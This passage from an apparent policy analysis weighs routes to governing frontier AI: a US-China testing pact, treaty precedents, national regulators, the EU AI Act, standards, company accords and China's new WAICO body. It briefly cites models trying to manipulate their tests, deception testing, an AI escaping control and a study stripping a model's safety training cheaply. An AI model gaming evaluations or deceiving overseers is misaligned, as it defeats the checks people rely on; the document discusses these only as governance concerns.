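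The two governments would then agree on warning signs that such a capability was approaching. If the signs showed that the capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, each country's developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before reaching it. The pact would not permanently limit the speed of development. Wagman accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly, and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

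How well this would work depends on what one government can learn about the other country's companies. Most of Wagman's proposed signs are hard to see from abroad.

| Warning sign | What a rival could see from outside | What it would need from inside |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Very little | Work records and a common way to measure them |
| Models try to manipulate their tests | Behaviour of released models | Test logs for unreleased models |
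| Biological or hacking abilities rise sharply | Abilities of released models | Access to unreleased models |
| Computing use rises unusually fast | New data centres, power use and chip purchases | Records of what the chips are doing |
| Humans can see less of what AI systems do | Almost nothing | Access to staff and monitoring tools |

Suppose the brake applied once AI led a tenth of a company's research. Outsiders know that Claude passed that level between February and August 2026 only because Anthropic measured it and published the result. A Chinese developer that passed it could keep that secret, and the US government might find out only from an employee or a spy. Computing power is easier to monitor, but a company may add chips to serve more customers rather than to train a more dangerous model, so monitoring it would produce false alarms.

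Wagman discusses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside companies. The evaluators could read the logs, but she concedes that China still would not know whether an American lab was complying. It would have to trust evaluators whom the United States had approved, or send its own.

Technical checks might reduce the need for foreign inspectors. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and computing infrastructure. A proof might, for example, keep the model secret while showing that a training run stayed below a limit. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The training limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be easier to check than a model's abilities, but they would need regular updating.

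The harder cheating is to detect, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose that secretly working through a six-month pause is worth 100 points to a government, and that it gains nothing if caught. If its rival has a 10 per cent chance of catching it each month, the chance over the whole pause is 47 per cent, and a penalty above about 113 points makes the expected loss from cheating greater than the expected gain. At 5 per cent a month, the chance over the whole pause falls to 26 per cent and the penalty has to exceed about 277 points. Both penalties would need to be larger if a cheater caught in the sixth month could keep what its developers had learned.

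The two powers may also think that winning the AI race would gain them more than any penalty could take away. In July Trump said that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period", as quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). A government that believed this would cheat unless it was almost certain to be caught. Fear of catastrophe might restrain it, since an AI system that escaped control would threaten its own country too, but the penalty would then have little effect.

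It is also unclear who would impose the penalty. Washington already limits the chips China can buy, and Bessent noted that China was ordering few of those still available to it, so a threat to cut off more has limited force. *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), an earlier article, proposed rewarding compliance with market access and punishing violations with escalating costs. It called an understanding between the two powers essential but insufficient, because only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure. Wagman's proposal therefore relies on other governments for enforcement.

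### How two rivals drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution calling for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not propose drafts until August and September 1965, and these conflicted. The United States was considering a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, which West Germany and other allies would help crew and control, and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that ruled this out.

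The United States and the Soviet Union made progress in private talks in late 1966, as Washington gave up on the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. They agreed that no nuclear power could transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. The United States interpreted this as allowing it to keep its own weapons on allied territory, and Moscow did not challenge that interpretation.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union tabled separate but identical drafts at a disarmament committee in Geneva. They had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons and to let any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep its own. That covered the two of them, Britain, France and China. They left the article on inspections blank because Western European countries already had a joint system of nuclear inspectors and did not want the IAEA to replace it.

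Other governments then spent ten months changing the rest.

| Subject | Identical drafts, August 1967 | Treaty, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading weapons | Ban on transferring or acquiring them | Same |
| Who may keep weapons | States that had tested before 1967 | Same |
| Inspections | Blank | IAEA safeguards on states without nuclear weapons |
| Disarmament | A goal in the preamble | A legal duty to negotiate in good faith |
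| Peaceful technology | A right to use it and exchange information | Also a duty on those able to help others develop it |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a vote on extending it |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if most parties want them |

Mexico had proposed a stronger duty to disarm, with aims that included ending nuclear tests and eliminating stockpiles. The two powers accepted only a duty to negotiate. Italy pressed for a treaty of limited duration, and Sweden for regular reviews. States without nuclear weapons also wanted protection against nuclear attack. They got a separate Security Council resolution on assistance, but no guarantee in the treaty.

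The General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July. To enter into force, it needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, which it had by March 1970.

The two powers took two years to turn rival drafts into a common one, while the larger negotiation took less than half as long. The United States spent some of those two years consulting its allies, so rivalry did not cause the whole delay. A joint draft from Washington and Beijing would still probably remove the largest obstacle to a wider treaty, and letting other states amend it need not add years.

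The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a pact on AI look more achievable than it is, because that treaty let both powers keep their arsenals and mainly restricted everyone else, while the testing rule would restrict their own companies. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer comparison, because the same two powers agreed to limit their own missile defences. Their talks began in November 1969, and the treaty took effect less than three years later. Each side could check compliance by satellite, because radars and launch sites are hard to hide. Satellites could not detect most of Wagman's warning signs, which are inside a company's computers.

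### Rivals, allies and everyone else

Two rivals may take longer to agree than twenty allies. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, as the Financial Times reported (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026)). The nine governments could agree fairly easily because the measures were aimed at a country outside the group. Rivals also bring other disputes into their negotiations. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan at the same Shenzhen meeting where AI was discussed.

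An agreement between two states also ends when either leaves. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the missile treaty, which ended the following June. The Non-Proliferation Treaty continued to bind almost every other country after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Washington or Beijing could still leave an AI pact that had more members, but the remaining members could keep its tests and inspectors in place until a later government wanted to return.

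States that did not shape the terms may refuse them. India took part in the Geneva negotiations but rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let some states keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and has never joined the treaty, and neither have Israel and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons. France and China, which the treaty allowed to keep theirs, stayed out until 1992.

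Governments without nuclear weapons could win concessions because the treaty required them to give up the valuable option of building their own. A testing rule would require much less of a country with no frontier developers, so that country would have less to bargain with. Its cooperation would matter more if developers tried to escape the rule by training models abroad. The United States and China would then need other governments to report large data centres and block untested models, and those governments could ask for access to AI or a say over the threshold in return.

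Chatham House recommends preparing treaty texts with agreed red lines in advance, so that governments can adopt them quickly in a crisis. If the United States and China drafted such a text, other states could negotiate their amendments before a crisis.

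## Can national law, standards and company agreements do the job?

The United States and China don't need a treaty to regulate companies on their own territory. A government can also reach foreign companies by making compliance with its rules a condition of selling in its market, as the European Union does for AI. This avoids ratification, but the rules cover only models that enter that market. Technical standards and promises between companies can spread further, but companies usually don't have to follow them unless a law requires it.

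### Two plans for an American regulator

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body to test frontier models. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that American brokerage firms fund. FINRA polices those firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator.

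The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin. Developers would at first hand over frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous hacking and biological abilities, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. This requirement would be close to the testing rule, but would apply only to the US market.

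Hassabis wants the body to update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and eventually to write its own secret tests so that developers can't train on the questions. No foreign parliament would have to approve an update. But the workload could be heavy. If the four models Google released in seven weeks in autumn 2026 had all counted as frontier, and each review had taken the full 30 days, the body would have been testing two or three Google models at a time.

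Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground unsafe aircraft, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Such an agency could bind companies from its first day, but Congress would almost certainly have to create it. The watchdog Hassabis proposed could start with companies that volunteered, which helps explain why he hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

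Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which the White House was reviewing in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Neither Hassabis's body nor Amodei's agency appears to have been set up by early December 2026.

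The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

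Customers could push developers to take even a voluntary test. In August the White House was working on a pre-release checkpoint for powerful models, and PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested that banks might treat it as a seal of inspection. A developer that wanted to sell to banks would then find the test hard to refuse, but one that gave its model away, or used it only for its own research, would not face that pressure.

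### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can demand information, run its own tests and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But unlike the proposed testing rule, the Act does not require an independent evaluator to test every such model before release.

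The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in June 2024, about 38 months later. Neither the Council of Ministers nor the European Parliament needed unanimity. The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The slow negotiations had one advantage, because a law passed in 2022 would have missed the models that now matter most.

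The duties then took effect in stages. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine their developers until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

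The Act can be updated faster than it was written. The Commission alone may revise the computing threshold, and, much like under tacit acceptance, the revision takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. This speed is useful because, if the computing needed falls threefold each year, a model that required 10^25 calculations in June 2024 would require about a sixteenth of that by December 2026. The Commission can also designate a model as dangerous even if it falls below the threshold.

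### Certifying countries

A national law does little about a country that lets its companies do as they like. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Under the testing rule, this would work as follows:

1. The organisation would set minimum standards for national oversight, such as a law that requires testing and a regulator able to enforce it.
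2. Each government would write its own law and supervise its own companies.
3. The organisation's auditors would check both the law and how well the regulator applied it, and then certify the country or refuse to.
4. Members would ban imports of products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them specialised chips.

Trager and colleagues' scheme would not require international auditors to examine every model, so a government could keep most of its companies' secrets within the country. The scheme draws on the Financial Action Task Force and the international agencies for aviation and shipping. It covers only civilian AI, because states would be unlikely to let outsiders examine military projects.

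American aviation policy shows how such pressure works. The FAA checks whether other countries supervise their airlines according to international standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could then keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico worked on its oversight and regained the top rating in September 2023. Although the FAA was judging the Mexican regulator, Mexican airlines lost business, which gave them a reason to want better supervision.

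AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with an uncertified model, and anyone can copy a downloadable model without importing a product. Members would also have to be willing to act against large countries. If the United States failed the audit, a ban on products that depended on American AI would cover much of what other countries buy, so they might certify the United States anyway.

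Since 2023, governments' AI safety institutes have begun testing models together, and the OECD has begun collecting companies' reports on their own practices. In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman revived the idea of certifying countries, with access to American models as the reward. But no international body yet certifies countries' supervision of frontier AI or can trigger trade restrictions against them.

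### Technical standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes AI standards through a committee it shares with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Each country's national standards body, which may be a government agency or a private association, casts one vote. Many of the experts who draft the standards are employed by companies. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, so a single country can't block it. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

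The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, also admits companies and universities to its technical work. Members have four weeks to comment on the finished text of a purely technical standard, and the standard passes if none of the comments are substantive. For a standard with regulatory consequences, governments get at least three months' notice, and a single government can block approval at the final meeting. A method for recording test results might qualify for the four-week procedure, but a threshold that determined which models companies could sell probably would not.

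Both kinds of standard are voluntary until a legislature writes them into law or a buyer demands them in a contract. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. World Trade Organization rules also push governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these are suitable. A standard can therefore become law in dozens of countries without a treaty, although each country decides when to adopt it.

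Three years is too long to wait for a list of tests or a computing threshold. The delay matters less for a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how a company should manage the risks of AI. Private auditors can certify that a company follows it, but the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. For the testing rule, international standards could describe how to conduct a test and report its uncertainty, and national regulators could choose the tests and the threshold.

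### Company agreements

Companies can act faster than any legislature if their leaders agree. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The statement explains that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but it does not commit anyone to slow down.

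On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the companies needed to pace frontier development. Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The most concrete result was a promise of access for outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to giving them offices, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). If the two companies keep the promise, evaluators could see models that the companies use internally, which the testing rule would miss.

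Amodei acknowledged that a slowdown among democracies could last only as long as their companies stayed ahead of China's. If American developers were six months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in a year. Amodei therefore wants governments involved too, and their role could include an agreement with China to test models before release.

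The companies also face a legal risk at home. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

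American courts have been wary of accepting safety as a reason to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The subscribers would still have to prove an agreement, and executives who endorse the same essay have not necessarily promised each other anything. Sharing test methods is probably much less legally risky than agreeing not to release stronger models before a set date. A statute requiring the delay would remove most of the risk, but the companies would again have to wait for Congress to pass it.

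On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the signatories committed to. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outsider also assesses it, and a board committee receives all the reports.

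Unlike the testing rule, the accord covers training as well as release. But the outside auditor judges whether a company's controls are working as intended and has no power to stop a release. The text contains no capability threshold or limit on the pace of development. It also does not impose penalties or require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS points out in *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

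Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Those meetings could keep the commitments current, but the companies would be revising rules that apply to themselves.

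| Route | Who decides | How fast | Who is bound | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU governments and Parliament, by majority | 38 months from proposal to law | Companies that offer AI in the EU | The Commission and national authorities |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board under federal oversight | New tests perhaps every quarter | At first nobody, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | The body, with federal agencies |
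| Amodei's agency | Congress, then the agency | Depends on Congress | Frontier developers | The agency |
| Certified jurisdictions | Member states and an international body | No body exists yet | Companies, through their own country's law | National regulators, audited from abroad |
| ISO/IEC standard | National standards bodies, by two-thirds | About three years | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Private auditors or regulators |
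| ITU standard | Governments, with companies taking part | At least one to three months once a draft is ready | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | National regulators or buyers |
| White House accord | Six companies and the president | 17 days after Amodei's essay | Nobody in law | Company staff, directors and outside auditors |

### Industry influence

Critics of industry-funded regulation worry that companies will write lenient rules for themselves. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare a FINRA-style body to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated, a system that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also note that companies currently decide, one release at a time, what evaluators may see, and an evaluator who finds too many problems may not be invited back.

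The proposed solution is to divide the work. Only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means, companies would fund shared testing equipment, and independent organisations would run the tests. Companies would commit to several years of both funding and access, including access to internal models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. This is more convincing than relying on a mostly independent board alone, because board members' interests can change over time.

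A coalition of advocacy groups went further in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories. The coalition wants the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. A public agency would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies, so it could come to depend on the industry even if taxpayers funded all of it.

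David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, suspects the opposite, that the leading companies want strict rules to hold back their competitors. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that, if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a poor way to judge their motives, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Hassabis's plan would reduce the risk of capture by exempting models below the frontier, and so most start-ups and universities, although a new company would face the full test as soon as it caught up.

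### Conflicting rules

National rules can also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would set uniform standards across the United States to avoid a patchwork of state laws, while the coalition wants Congress to set a minimum and let states add to it. A single standard is cheaper to follow, but if Congress chose a weak one, companies would escape stricter state laws.

Differences between countries' rules usually make compliance slower or more expensive, but not impossible. If American and European regulators each needed 30 days to test a model, a developer could submit it to both at once and wait 30 days, or to one after the other and wait 60. The regulators could save more time by accepting each other's results, once they trusted each other's methods.

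Secrecy is a harder problem, because a test that reveals how a model could attack a power grid is itself sensitive. Washington might classify the result while a European regulator demanded to see it, and the company could not obey both. Nguyen and colleagues propose separate levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for governments. They also want to reserve seats for allied governments, which would otherwise be reluctant to let a body funded by American industry set international standards. A European regulator might accept the body's public rating, but it would have to do so without seeing all the evidence.

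### The power to cut others off

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models show how quickly a national government can act and the danger this poses to other countries. The order blocked foreign nationals' access, and the models were offline overnight. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch its next model only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems it had identified.

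None of the treaty procedures used for shipping, aviation or the ozone layer could have stopped a dangerous model so quickly. But users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else abroad, and their governments had no vote. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He did not blame anyone for the shutdown, but he wanted countries to "build out and diversify". India proposed a $5 billion fund to develop its own AI.

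A standards body like the one Hassabis proposes would make American decisions more predictable for developers, who would know the tests and the timetable in advance. It would do much less to protect foreign customers, because the government could still impose export controls on a model that had passed. Allies with seats on the body would have a say in the tests but not in American export policy.

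Countries could protect themselves by keeping copies of downloadable models on their own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. But if evaluators later find a dangerous ability in such a model, its developer can't recall the copies, and a national regulator can act only against the users it can identify.

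## What is lost when most countries are left out?

Clubs, a pact between the United States and China, and national laws all save time by leaving most governments out of the decision. This could make the rules less legitimate, because people who live with the risks of AI would have no say in them. AI development might also move to countries the rules do not cover, and excluded states might set up rival institutions. How much each of these problems matters depends on the kind of rule and on which states are left out.

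### Having no say

A criminal can use a model built in California to attack a hospital in Togo. If the United States and China set the threshold in the testing rule alone, they would decide how much of that risk 191 other countries had to accept. Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

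Governments outside the leading group also accept that AI moves fast, and African governments treated its speed as a reason to get involved sooner. In April 2025 they adopted a declaration in Kigali that recognised "the exponential pace of development and adoption", as quoted in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025). They also proposed a $60 billion fund for African AI.

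Small states can also hold up a text they had no part in writing. When a few leaders brought the Copenhagen Accord to the full climate conference in 2009, Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money on offer to "30 pieces of silver" and said, "Our future is not for sale." Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela and a few others refused to adopt the accord, so the conference only took note of it. A year later in Cancún, after more open talks, governments adopted much of the same content over Bolivia's objection. Leaving most countries out of the drafting probably delayed the agreement by about a year, but it did not prevent it.

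Excluded countries may know things that the drafters don't. The Financial Action Task Force's rules made banks nervous about customers in poor countries. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to support their families. Barclays feared penalties if one of these customers turned out to be a criminal, although no rule required it to drop them all. An AI club could have a similar effect if suppliers stopped serving countries whose regulators looked weak. Governments in those countries would be more likely to foresee this than officials in Paris or Washington.

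But membership of a broad body does not guarantee influence. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. A ministry with two people working on technology can send one of them to a meeting in Geneva, but it cannot comment on every draft or join every working group. Inviting all 193 states does little for legitimacy unless someone also pays for travel and technical advice.

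### Where development can go

Shipping shows how a few small states can undermine a rule. Owners can register a ship in a country they have never visited, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's fleet by capacity. A safety treaty without those three would leave out much of the industry.

Frontier AI is harder to move. Suppose training a model takes 10^26 calculations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips, plus a building and a power supply large enough for them. Few countries have these. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai,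 also describes computing power as concentrated in a few countries and leading companies. A rule on training could therefore cover nearly all frontier models even if most of the world's states were left out.

States left out still matter if they host large data centres. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model there on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips, which American export controls made hard to get in China. The testing rule would apply if the engineers' company later released the model from China, because the rule covers companies on a member's territory. But a limit on training would not cover the training in Malaysia unless Malaysia had joined.

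Coverage also gets harder to maintain over time. If the computation needed for the same ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the model that needed 29,000 chips would need only about 1,100 three years later, even if chips got no faster. Dozens of countries could host that many. More advanced models would exist by then, but an ability that was dangerous at first would still be dangerous. A small group could control it initially but would have to admit more members as the number of chips needed fell.

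None of this applies once a developer publishes a model's weights. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of a large Meta model with one graphics processor and less than $200. For a downloadable model, the country that matters most is the one whose developer publishes it, because a test can only prevent harm before publication. After that, neither a club nor a treaty with 193 parties could recall the copies. Wide membership would still help the police, who need other countries to outlaw misuse and hand over evidence.

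### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed soon afterwards. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Sixteen are in Asia, counting Russia, and 13 are in Africa. Brazil and Serbia have also signed, but no G7 country has.

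Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the main terms of the agreement.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Organs | A Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Quorum | Two-thirds of the member states |
| Voting | Consensus, or two-thirds of members present and voting if every effort at consensus fails |
| Joining | Open to any state, with the Council's approval |
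| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| Leaving | At least one year's notice |
| Money | Members' contributions and project income, plus gifts from others, including companies, if the Council approves |
| Scope | Civilian AI only |

Critics of consensus recommend this kind of voting rule. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could take a decision. Magliveras worries that with only three members, a single vote could be enough, but this could happen only if one of the two members present abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both.

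The agreement appears to give the Council little power to restrict anyone. The functions Magliveras lists are matching suppliers with buyers, building skills, coordinating strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. Magliveras thinks the organisation could one day produce binding principles without a separate treaty, but describes no article that lets it impose AI rules on its members, so they could apparently ignore standards they disliked.

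China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). The organisation needed two more ratifications to exist legally.

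Li's proposal led to a signed agreement in just under a year. The UN took about 11 months to agree on the resolution creating its scientific panel and Dialogue, so the Chinese project was slightly slower, but it produced a treaty. One government ran the project, and the agreement required little of the others. This is evidence that a body open to every state can be founded quickly, but it is very little evidence of how fast such a body could agree on the testing rule.

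SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories account for nearly half of the world's population. The share is closer to two-fifths, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. Most of the other members have limited AI industries, and SESEC asks whether open membership will lead to real pluralism or simply spread standards that China has written.

### Two ideas of who belongs

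A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI instruments and institutions and distinguished two approaches to membership. Western-led bodies mostly admit states that share certain values, accepting a smaller membership in return for cohesion. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, refers to extending cooperation to other states "that share the same values". WAICO is open to any sovereign state and accepts vaguer common principles in return for breadth.

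Guey and colleagues scored each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasised each of several principles. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety.

| Instrument or institution | Who can join | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 |
| UN scientific panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 |
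| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 |

Closing the gap between rich and poor countries was a central aim of none of the eight Western-led instruments, but of six of the other seven. This supports the complaint that the existing clubs neglect what most governments want from AI.

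The scores are rough. They depend on the researchers' judgment, and nobody has checked whether other readers would score the texts the same way. The 15 cases are a selection from more than a hundred. A text that fully endorsed all five principles would score +1, because three count as positive and only two as negative. Guey and colleagues also had to compare China's early statements of intent with finished laws, which tend to be more specific.

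Their three predictions fit the signed agreement and the list of members fairly well. The members are mostly developing countries, and the agreement sets no political test for joining, although the Council has to approve each application. Of the first 37 signatories, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies. The predictions were not very risky, since reports had already indicated which regions the invited countries came from.

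Exclusion is less clearly the reason China founded the organisation. Guey and colleagues borrow the idea of "competitive regime creation" from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, who argued that dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge the rules of old ones. China is outside the G7 and the network of AI testing institutes, but it founded the organisation despite having a seat in every UN forum on AI. Guey and colleagues also point out that China has long wanted to write rules for AI rather than follow other countries' rules. Admitting China to more Western clubs might have made the organisation less appealing to other governments without stopping China from founding it.

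A rival institution isn't always harmful. China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after the US Congress had spent years holding up a reform to give emerging economies more votes at the International Monetary Fund. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany, and financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank. WAICO could similarly help poorer countries use AI while other bodies work on safety.

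WAICO would do more damage to a club that relied on market access, because governments outside the club could look for other suppliers through WAICO, whose functions include matching governments with suppliers. The club would lose some of its influence over developers, and two sets of test standards might develop. Neither effect requires WAICO to have power to bind its members.

### Whether more members mean weaker rules

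The argument that reluctant members water down an agreement depends on the assumption that everyone has to accept the same rule. The political scientist Michael Gilligan challenged this assumption in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). His mathematical model lets states commit to different levels of the same policy. In the model, there is no trade-off between how many states join and how much they commit to, because a reluctant state can make a small commitment without reducing anyone else's.

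In the earlier example with nine states, the least willing one, at 10 on a scale of strictness, limited a common rule to below 20. If each state could accept its own level, that state might agree to 15 while the one at 90 stayed at 90. Trade agreements work this way, since each country has its own list of tariffs. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did too, giving developing countries ten extra years to comply, and every UN member eventually joined it.

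The idea works less well for the testing rule. Cuts in chemicals add up, so a small cut by one country still helps everyone, but a single country with lenient tests could release a model that does harm everywhere. Countries that host frontier developers therefore need roughly the same threshold. Other countries could have lighter duties, such as reporting large data centres and serious incidents, and the rule would be almost as effective.

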